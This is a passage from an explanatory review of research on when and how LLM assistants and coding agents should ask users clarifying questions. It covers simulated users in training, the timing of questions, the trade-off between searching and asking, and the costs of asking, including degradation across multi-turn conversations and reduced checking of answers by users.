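Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this directly. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Some simulated users were models prompted to play a person, as in CollabLLM. Another was a model fine-tuned on what users had written in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The reward was always the average of the scores that two language models gave the whole conversation.

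The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two of the assistants side by side and chose the better one, for at least five turns. People preferred the assistant trained with the prompted user to the untrained one 51% of the time, so that training made no detectable difference. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the prompted user 57% of the time.

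Automated tests showed what had gone wrong.

| Simulated user in training | Score with the basic prompted user | Score with the fine-tuned user | Checklist items met on real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1% |
| Prompted, basic | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% |
| Prompted, with real first messages | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.6% |
| Prompted, with varied personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real conversations | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5% |

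*Results from Suh and colleagues. Scores are out of 100. The last column uses requests from WildChat users that the researchers kept out of training.*

With the basic prompted user, all four trained assistants look about equally good. With the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with the basic prompted user scores almost 10 points below the best. A developer who trains and tests with the same simulated user could therefore see a 20-point gain that mostly disappears with real people. Testing with a different kind of simulated user is an inexpensive way to find this problem before recruiting people.

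Prompting a larger, newer model to play the user did not significantly improve the assistant. Assistants trained with prompted users based on newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters met 57.5% and 59.2% of the checklist items, compared with 57.7% for the older model. However, increasing the size of the fine-tuned user model from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the figure from 60.7% to 64.8%.

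*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in how closely simulated messages match real ones. It scores the match on vocabulary, sentence structure and similar features, with 1 being a perfect match. As prompted Gemma 3 models grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, their score fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while the score for versions fine-tuned on WildChat rose from 0.75 to 0.86.

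Naous and colleagues also measured whether simulated users criticized the assistant at the same points as real users did. A prompted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did best, with an F1 score of 79, against 74 for the largest fine-tuned Gemma model. Gemini also labelled the real reactions and judged the simulated ones, which may have raised its score. For training an assistant to ask clarifying questions, a simulated user's reactions probably matter more than its vocabulary.

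The study by Suh and colleagues seems to conflict with the picture study, in which training with a prompted simulated user produced an assistant that worked better with people. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. In the picture study, the simulated user only had to look up facts in a description, and the reward depended on those facts. In the writing study, it had to react to drafts and decide what to request next, and the reward was an overall impression. In the WildChat tests, the fine-tuned user's advantage was largest for creative writing (13 points) and not significant for mathematics or coding. A prompted user may therefore be good enough for practising questions about facts, such as which San Jose the user means, but less suitable for practising how to help someone who is still working out what they want. Suh and colleagues didn't measure clarifying questions separately,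 so this is a guess.

### Practising with difficult users

In the picture study, making overly helpful simulated users less helpful in training did not improve results with impatient users. When the number of questions was fixed, the version trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of details from such users, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient ones.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with another kind of difficult user in *Not Every User Says It All*. They trained agents that use software tools to handle shop orders and travel bookings. To create a "weak" user, they gave each sentence of the simulated user's replies up to a 40% chance of being replaced with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated user didn't know which sentences the agent had missed.

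| Qwen3.5 4B, trained with | Shop orders, ordinary user | Shop orders, weak user | Bookings, ordinary user | Bookings, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Ordinary users | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Weak users | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

*Tasks completed, from Bao and colleagues. Weak users lose 40% of their sentences.*

Weak users made every agent less successful, and training with them didn't help the agents handle them. Neither mixing ordinary and weak users nor gradually making the users weaker improved results by more than the variation between training runs.

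Asking more often didn't help either. When Bao and colleagues told the booking agents that replies might be incomplete, the agents asked five times as often after a missing sentence, but their success rate changed by less than 2 points. The researchers then replayed 150 conversations from the point where the agent had apparently missed a needed detail. Restoring the lost words raised success by 11 points. Asking the user to repeat them at that point recovered about 41% of this gain, or 25% in the 105 conversations that passed a further check. Asking after every missing sentence recovered only 12% of it. The agents needed to recognize which missing details mattered.

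Standard GRPO doesn't teach this well because the lost sentences make the rewards depend partly on luck. Of two conversations in which the agent behaved equally well, one may succeed only because the user's travel date reached the agent. Training would then reinforce everything the agent did in that conversation. But luck can't fully explain the results of the picture study, because its impatient user answered the same number of questions in every conversation about a given request.

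Bao and colleagues got better results with STAGPO, a method that gives each turn its own credit. Before every action, the agent writes a short note about what the task needs, what is still missing and what its tools have returned. Training compares turns from different conversations when their notes describe the same situation. An agent that asks for a missing date can then get credit for that question, separately from the rest of the conversation.

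With weak users, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 81.5% of bookings when trained with STAGPO and 74.8% when trained with GRPO. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the figures were 76.8% and 72.0%. The researchers say STAGPO makes training with weak users useful, but their results suggest that its better credit assignment matters more than the weak users. After STAGPO training with only ordinary users, the larger model still completed 80.8% of bookings with weak ones, so training with weak users added less than a percentage point. For the smaller model, it added about 4 points. All the users were simulated, and the marker showed the agent where something was missing, whereas a real person who forgets to mention a travel date gives no such signal.

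People may also become impatient for reasons that these simulations leave out. The simulated impatient user in the picture study stopped at a random point regardless of how good the questions were, but real participants stopped sooner with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues propose a simulated user whose patience depends on how much important information is still missing. An assistant trained with such a user could learn to ask about the most important details first, because each good answer would bring the user closer to stopping.

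## Asking during coding and other long tasks

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs programs until it decides the job is done. It may take a hundred steps and can ask the user a question at any of them, whereas an assistant that books a single flight has one obvious moment to ask, just before it pays. The agent can also often find the missing information itself, in the code or in the user's old messages.

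A wrong guess does more damage in a long task because later steps build on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. By then the user has probably turned to other work, so the agent may wait a long time for an answer if it asks a question.

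### What questions recover

Most controlled tests remove details from a complete task and compare how an agent performs with the full instructions, with the shortened ones, and with the shortened ones plus a simulated user it can question. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects, each with automated tests that check the fix. GPT-4o shortened the reports and also played the user. As the user, it had access to the full report and the names of the files that needed changing.

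When the prompt required them to ask questions, all the models solved more problems than they did from the shortened report alone, up to 74% more, but fewer than they did with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full report, compared with up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

These percentages overstate how much asking helps, because an agent solves some problems even without the missing details. A better measure is the fraction of the lost success that asking restores, and two later studies report the figures needed to calculate it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) used the same problem reports but had a separate model ask all its questions before the coding agent started. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software projects based on paid jobs on the freelance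 marketplace Upwork, and had the agent question a simulated client before writing any code.

| Tasks | Coding model | Who asks | Details missing | With questions | Full instructions | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 problem reports | Seed OSS 36B | GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% | 69% |
| 250 problem reports | Seed OSS 36B | CLARITI, a trained 8B model | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 75% |
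| 100 client projects | GPT-5.6 Luna | The coding model | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| 100 client projects | GLM-5.3 Flash | The coding model | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

*Share of tasks solved, from Asking What Matters and SWE-Clar. The last column is the gain from questions divided by the gain from full instructions.*

By asking questions, GPT-5 reached 86% of its success rate with full instructions, but this recovered only 69% of the loss caused by incomplete instructions. Recovering half to three quarters of the loss is still a much larger benefit than questions gave on the factual tasks in earlier sections.

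Asking questions may help less on ordinary requests. When Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues compared their shortened reports with real vague ones, the real ones contained more code snippets, error messages and file references, which give an agent more to work with. But the test also makes questions look less useful than they are, because Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled the gaps from what it already knew about these well-known projects. That raised its score without questions, and it wouldn't work on a company's private code.

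### Whether agents ask unprompted

Requiring an agent to ask questions shows how much asking can help, but the agent also has to recognize when it needs to ask. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave each agent either the full or the shortened report and let it choose whether to ask questions. In a neutral prompt, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong one, they told it that questions were critical to success.

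| Model | Neutral prompt, shortened report | Neutral prompt, full report | Strong prompt, shortened report | Strong prompt, full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

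*Share of reports on which each agent asked something, worked out from the error rates in Ambig-SWE.*

The strong prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of report apart, made Llama ask about nearly everything, and made DeepSeek almost stop asking. A developer who changes the model therefore has to test the prompt again. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that read the code for longer first.

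One remedy is to have a separate agent decide whether to ask. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent spot missing information and another write code, and tested this system on shortened versions of the same problem reports. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. They report that this greatly narrowed the gap with an agent given full instructions, and that the system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

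*CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that Edwards and Schuster's approach still often misses necessary questions. CONTRA searches widely for possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. For all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5, it gave the best balance between finding necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones when limited to five questions per task.

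### Looking before asking

An agent shouldn't ask for what it can easily look up. In *Ambig-SWE*, the two Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and then asked about four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions straight away, some of them about details it could have found in the code. Yet the answers Claude Sonnet 4 received added almost as much to the original report as the answers Qwen received (0.171 against 0.179 on one measure).

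The location of the faulty file is a typical example of something an agent can find without asking. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems on which the user gave it file locations and 38% of the others. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 67% and 61%, which suggests that stronger agents gain less from this help. The comparison is loose because each model chose when to ask and may have done so on different kinds of problems. Qwen did slightly worse with the locations, and in its logs it searched again for files that the user had just named.

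Looking takes time too, and may find nothing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this choice. Let p be the probability that the fact is somewhere in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance for the next search falls to 21% after one failure and to 8% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact.

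How long an agent should search before asking depends on how much a question would disturb the person. In one example, the person is free half the time, and the agent has nothing else to do. If an interruption is at most 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, the agent should ask at once. If it is 3 times as bad, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8 times as bad, after three. The value-of-information rule applies here too, with searching as an alternative to guessing.

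### Which details to ask about

A vague problem report may lack several facts, and a busy user won't want to supply them all. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig sorted missing information into six kinds and had GPT-5 rewrite the reports with different kinds removed. They then trained a statistical model to predict from the remaining information whether the coding agent would succeed. They weighted each kind using Shapley values, which come from game theory and average the difference each item makes in combination with the others. The weights appear below, with the questions that two models asked.

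| Kind of information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to build the fix | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps that reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
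| Outside documents | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

*From Asking What Matters.*

Error messages probably help most because they point to where the program failed. The rest of the ranking is less certain because the margins of error overlap. The weights measure how strongly each kind of information affected the prediction, not the effect of asking about it.

The study also argues that people most often omit things that matter less, but its figures conflict. Its table shows error information missing from 65% of vague reports and expected behavior missing from 33%, while the text reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable and the most often missing, and a model that simply asked about the most common gap would do well.

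### Why more questions did not reliably help

In the same study, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and the user could answer a smaller share of them. GPT-5 judged a question answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. By this measure, only about 37% of GPT-5's own questions were answerable. The answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as an error log or a version number, while the others were often about the program's internal workings.

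One report describes unwanted spaces in a PDF file. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, a short example and the software versions. One of GPT-5's questions was whether the spaces were explicit or came from "glue", the stretchable spacing that the typesetting program inserts. Few people who report a problem would know the answer.

CLARITI learned this from a reward with four parts. Its training began with imitation of 3,000 examples and continued with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. A judge model checked each set of questions in order:

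1. **Not redundant.** What share of the questions ask for something the report doesn't already contain?
2. **Varied.** What share differ from one another and from questions about other reports?
3. **Answerable.** What share does the full report answer?
4. **Relevant.** What is the average weight of the information they ask for?

A set of questions that failed any check received no reward and skipped the remaining checks. Otherwise the reward was the average of the four scores. The order matters because questions about something already in the report are easy to answer, so a model could otherwise raise its answerability score by asking them. The researchers didn't reward success on the coding task, since that would have required a complete coding run for every set of questions.

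CLARITI and GPT-5 performed about equally well, with CLARITI's success rate of 36.8% only three problems in 250 above GPT-5's. But CLARITI needed fewer questions, averaging 3.0 to GPT-5's 5.1. The relevance score may explain part of this difference. The score is an average, so adding a question about a low-weight detail lowers it, even if the answer would help.

An agent can also ask too few questions. After the imitation stage alone, the model asked 1.5 questions on average, and the coding agent solved just 24.2% of the problems, barely more than with no questions. Those questions scored slightly higher than GPT-5's for both answerability and relevance, but scoring each question separately doesn't measure whether the agent asked enough of them.

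Removing the answerability check from the reward cut success from 36.8% to 24.4%, while removing the relevance check cut it to 32.0%. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. But GPT-5 nano's questions led to 29.6% success, though they were no more answerable than those of the model trained without the answerability check. Nano asked twice as many questions, so the number of useful answers may explain more of the difference in success than clutter does.

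### Building software for a client

In *SWE-Clar*, the agent has to build new software rather than respond to a problem report about an existing program. The client's request leaves out important requirements. Each task is based on a job that paid at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, and a second copy of the model checks each reply before the agent sees it. The agent can ask as many questions as it likes, but must then finish the work without further help.

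The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the projects. A project counts as complete only if the software passes every test, which partly explains the low scores without questions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of projects without asking questions, but met 37.5% of the individual requirements. It met 82.7% when it asked questions and 93.2% when it was given the complete requirements.

The agents stopped asking questions early. When they started work, the client had fully revealed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the first request, depending on the model. The agents could work out some of the remaining requirements from the files they had.

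Li, Wang and colleagues also had each agent answer 512 questions about what the client wanted, in a separate run so these questions couldn't influence the code. The agents still misunderstood 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Misunderstanding was therefore much less common than failing to obtain the information. The third source of failure was the coding itself. In 6% to 8% of all cases, an agent described a requirement correctly but its software failed the corresponding test.

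Smaller benchmarks test the questioning on its own. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) makes 750 short programming problems vague by removing the goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions and took an average of 1.5 turns for each one it recovered. Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 turns. These averages exclude conditions that a model never recovers, so they are informative only alongside the recovery rate.

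### When the answer arrives

An answer is worth less once the agent has built on a guess. Gulati and colleagues express this as a limit:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. If knowing the right San Jose is worth 9 points at the start and two thirds of the agent's actions so far depend on a guess, the answer is now worth at most 3. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its work. A coding agent usually can, though doing so takes time.

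In an experiment with 84 vague tasks and four models, researchers supplied the missing detail at fixed points, whether or not the agent had asked. They supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent normally needed with full instructions. The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require software tools.

| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing data source |
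|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

*Chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, from Gulati and colleagues.*

An agent that doesn't know the goal should ask almost immediately. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "after 10%" means at the first or second action. An answer about the data source helped less, but its benefit declined more slowly, perhaps because the agent could find some of the data by exploring.

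The abstract claims more than these results show. It states that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the task, but an answer at 30% still brought a quarter of the full benefit. It also states that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. However, late answers about a missing goal made practically no difference, and an answer about a missing rule in coding tasks still raised the score from 0.56 to 0.68 when it came at 90%. Only late answers about the data source led to scores clearly below the baseline, and that could be chance, since each curve is based on 5 to 28 combinations of task and model.

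*SWE-Clar* provides more evidence for asking early. When agents could keep questioning the client while they coded, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also answered fewer of the questions about requirements correctly, so the researchers suspect they confused old assumptions with new information. These were the two cheapest of the nine models, and stronger ones may handle interruptions better.

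An agent can start by reading files and still ask early. Reading doesn't commit it to an approach, so it can ask its questions afterward, before it builds anything on a guess.

Agents that choose when to ask tend to ask later. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions in which three models worked on vague office tasks and could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude asked its first 50% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but 52% could be too high or too low, because every task lacked a detail and only some could be solved without it.

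### Working while a question waits

An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Suppose it is building an online checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Suppose also that the user takes 30 minutes to reply, a 10-minute search of the shop's documents has an even chance of finding the answer, and writing the code for discounts will take 30 minutes once the agent has the answer. Whether it should ask or search first depends on whether it has other work to do, such as 40 minutes of work on the address and payment forms.

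| What the agent does first | No other work | 40 minutes of other work |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then ask if the search fails | 55 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Ask, then work or wait for the reply | 60 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Finish the other work, then ask | – | 100 minutes |

*Average time to finish the checkout.*

If the agent has no other work, searching first takes 40 minutes if it succeeds and 70 if it fails, for an average of 55, while asking first always takes 60. If the agent has other work, it can ask, build the forms, and have the reply by the time it is ready to start on the discounts. Searching first would then add 10 minutes without saving any. The worst choice is to wait until the agent is stuck before asking.

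Wang and colleagues prove a version of this result in their model, which also accounts for the burden of interrupting the person. Under some conditions, an agent should ask sooner when it has independent work to do. In one example, having that work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks more often may therefore be using the person's time well.

They also recommend letting agents withdraw a question. An agent with no other work could ask about the discounts, search while it waits, and cancel the question if it finds the answer. This lowers the average to 50 minutes and sometimes spares the user a reply, although the notification may already have interrupted them. In their model, allowing withdrawal reduced the total burden in every setting they examined. In 19% to 40% of the settings, it also increased the number of questions people answered, because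 it made early questions less burdensome.

### Several agents and one person

People increasingly run several agents at once. Wang and colleagues cite usage evidence that people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assign tasks to several agents and step in when one needs clarification, review or correction. They also cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees handled competing requests from agents and developed tools to triage them. When few people are available, staff at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which customer-service agents call for a person.

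When several questions are waiting for one person, answering one delays the others, and the best order depends on the whole queue. In one of the paper's examples, task A is urgent and has a 75% chance of being resolved by searching the records. Task B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first while the records are searched for A, because the search will probably resolve A and leave the person free for the third task. Fixed priority scores for each task can't produce both orders.

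The exact solution becomes impractical with many tasks, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. Their method solves each task alone and each pair of tasks together, and charges every pair for the extra cost of sharing one person:

price of sharing = cost of the pair with one person − cost of each task with its own person

Suppose two agents can only wait for a person's answers, one task is four times as urgent as the other, and the person is free half the time. The more urgent task's question then delays the less urgent task by two periods on average.

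In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method's average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking. Most of that gain came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking within each task. The average cost was only about 1% higher for a policy that made this choice but ignored the competition between tasks, so a developer whose users run a few agents can probably do without central coordination. With 48 tasks, the difference grew to 12%.

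A trial with language models carrying out purchasing tasks fits this pattern. When searching was expensive, coordination saved 11% on average if the person was seldom free and nothing if the person was always free. The savings when the person was seldom free varied widely across the ten groups of tasks tested. In the model, the agent never acts on a guess and every answer is correct. A real coding agent could build the likelier version of the discount rule while it waits for an answer and change the code if the user says otherwise, which is sensible when the change would be small.

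## What asking costs the user and the answer

The earlier calculations subtracted 1 point for every question, but that number was invented. A realistic penalty has to account for more than the seconds it takes to type "Costa Rica". Users may also get annoyed and give up, the model may use details less well when they arrive over several messages, and users may check the final answer less carefully.

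| Cost | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Time and effort | Seconds spent, number of questions answered, ratings of effort |
| Annoyance and giving up | Skipped questions, reasons for stopping, ratings of satisfaction |
| Worse use of information | Scores when the same facts arrive in several messages instead of one |
| Less checking | Time spent reading the answer, share of planted faults that people accept |

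Users notice effort and annoyance, so a survey can measure them. They are much less likely to notice that the model has lost a detail or that they have read the answer less closely.

### Effort and annoyance

People will answer many questions if the answers bring them closer to what they want. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) describes an online experiment in which people looked for a product by answering a system's questions. They answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% found the system helpful. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant.

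Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the product's description. At these error rates, a yes-or-no question that divides the possibilities evenly yields only 0.34 to 0.47 bits instead of 1, by the earlier formula for unreliable answers. Users would have to answer two to three times as many questions to provide the same information.

A bad clarifying question can be worse than none. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people complete web search tasks on a page that could display a question above the results. Participants could click one of up to five answers or ignore the question. When the task was to find information about Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", a middling one asked whether the user meant Bellevue in Nebraska, and a poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New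 York.

Poor questions lowered search performance and satisfaction, although a good question afterwards partly reversed these effects. Showing only the good questions led to better results, shorter sessions and less effort than always showing a question. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), another large user study, reports that mediocre questions also did harm, and that people may be better off searching without them. An assistant that asks everyone "Do you mean San Jose, Costa Rica?" is asking a question much like the one about Nebraska.

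These results may understate the annoyance in chat. As *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out, someone using a search engine can skip the question and go straight to the results. A chat assistant that waits for a reply doesn't give the user that option.

Skipped questions are also hard to interpret, since the person may have found the question irritating or may have already seen the right result on the page. For similar reasons, *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) looks for signs of dissatisfaction instead of treating clicks as a full measure of satisfaction, and leaves a comprehensive study of it to future work.

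Good questions seem to take little effort to answer in chat. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 90 people answered two multiple-choice questions before each of three recommendations. On average, they rated the first question's usefulness 7.7 out of 10 and the second's 8.0, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. But the researchers had picked the best of three candidates for each question, so an ordinary assistant's questions might get lower ratings.

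### When details arrive over several messages

A clarifying question also splits the details of a request between the user's first message and their reply, and models use details less reliably when they arrive separately.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on about 600 complete instructions for six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. They split each instruction into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per message. If the model asks a question, the simulated user tries to answer with the relevant piece.

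Laban, Hayashi and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it arrived complete. When all the pieces came as a list in one message, the models scored 95% as high as with the original wording, so rewording explains little of the loss. In the conference version (2026), the researchers add that they scored each split conversation by its best answer. The models therefore had several attempts in the split conversations and only one with the complete instruction.

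Most of the loss came from inconsistency, as the models could still do most of the tasks but not on every attempt. Laban and colleagues used the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction to estimate its best performance, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles to estimate its unreliability. Splitting the instructions lowered best performance by 16% and more than doubled unreliability.

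In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. Even a single question and answer could therefore cause the same problem.

Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team tested more recent models, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models and scored only the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the best score with complete instructions but lost 0.164, more than Luna, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily have a smaller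 loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts, even when the model can retrieve documents.

This lowers the value of an answer even when the assistant asked the right question. Suppose the assistant finds out which San Jose the user means, but then loses a detail and books a wrong ticket in a share s of cases. With the earlier figures, asking before buying a non-refundable ticket is worth

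10 − 30s − 1

If s is 0.1, asking is worth 6 points instead of 9. If s were as high as the losses that Li and colleagues measured, asking would be worth between 2.3 and 4.9 points, still more than the 1 point for booking at once. The advantage disappears when s reaches 0.27. Booking a flight is simpler than most of the tasks in these studies, so the real loss is probably smaller.

### How much of this loss comes from asking

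The split conversations don't isolate the drawbacks of asking, because the models often guessed instead. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers even after they received the missing facts. A model that asks first should avoid some of these mistakes.

Li and colleagues tested how much a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took completed conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovered only about a seventh of the average loss. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the earlier replies did harm in many conversations, since replacing them corrected 51% of the failures, but it also turned 15% of the successes into failures.

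Training can recover much more. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained five small models in two stages. The models first learned from examples to wait or ask when facts were missing, but this made them wait too often. In the second stage, each model was also given the whole problem in one message and trained to bring its word probabilities in the split conversation closer to those it gave for the complete problem. On school mathematics, this closed 75% to 100% of the gap.

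The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and the problems were easy, so larger models on harder tasks may benefit less. But the result suggests that much of the loss comes from a habit that developers can change. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the loss to models failing to work out what the user intends, not to a lack of ability.

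### Less checking of the final answer

Someone who has just answered a sensible question may assume that the assistant has understood the whole request. Zheng and colleagues tested whether this makes people check less. Half of their 180 participants received recommendations immediately, and the other half answered two questions first.

Each participant worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or choosing an apartment. Each decision had three parts, each with one firm requirement and one open preference. For the lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the open preference was whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts. Its answer had one paragraph on each part, about 200 words in all.

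The researchers had used language models to write the paragraphs in advance. Each participant saw three answers, one correct and two that each broke one firm requirement. A faulty paragraph still followed any preference the participant had stated. For example, it might recommend a lock that the buyer could install, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could use each answer unchanged or request changes to any paragraph.

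People who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each of the model's answers, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't. They also spent less time deciding whether to accept the answer, 60 seconds compared with 81. The difference in reading time was similar for correct answers, so extra time spent on faults doesn't fully explain it. These figures exclude the time spent answering the questions, so they don't show which group finished sooner.

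Participants accepted more answers unchanged when the model had asked questions first, whether the answers were correct (76% against 61%) or faulty (52% against 39%). The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty answers was about the same in both groups, which suggests that the questions made people more accepting but no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

| Response to faulty answers | No questions | Two questions | Fault in a part asked about | Fault in the other part |
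|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the fault in a request for changes | 38% | 30% | 23% | 37% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | 37% | 43% |

*Results from Zheng and colleagues. The last two columns divide the group that answered questions.*

The two groups differed statistically significantly only in how often people accepted the whole answer. Within the group that answered questions, people were significantly more likely to accept a fault, and less likely to name it, when it was in the part the assistant had asked about than when it was in the other part. The difference in noticing it was not significant. When the fault was in the other part, they accepted and named it about as often as the group without questions did.

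The questions had no significant effect on how often people opened the sources, how mentally demanding they found the evaluation, or how much they trusted the assistant. But people who had answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, and felt less need to double-check, so a developer who measured only satisfaction would count the questions as a success.

### What the prepared answers leave open

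The increase from 39% to 52% may exaggerate how much less carefully people checked for faults. Without questions, the assistant chose among the open preferences at random, so its answers suited people less well and gave them more reason to request changes. Someone who rejected a faulty answer because they disliked one of those choices would appear to have checked carefully without having noticed the fault. Requests based on preference did fall from 19% to 11% when the assistant asked questions. Comparisons that focus on the fault itself, such as whether people named it, were less clear.

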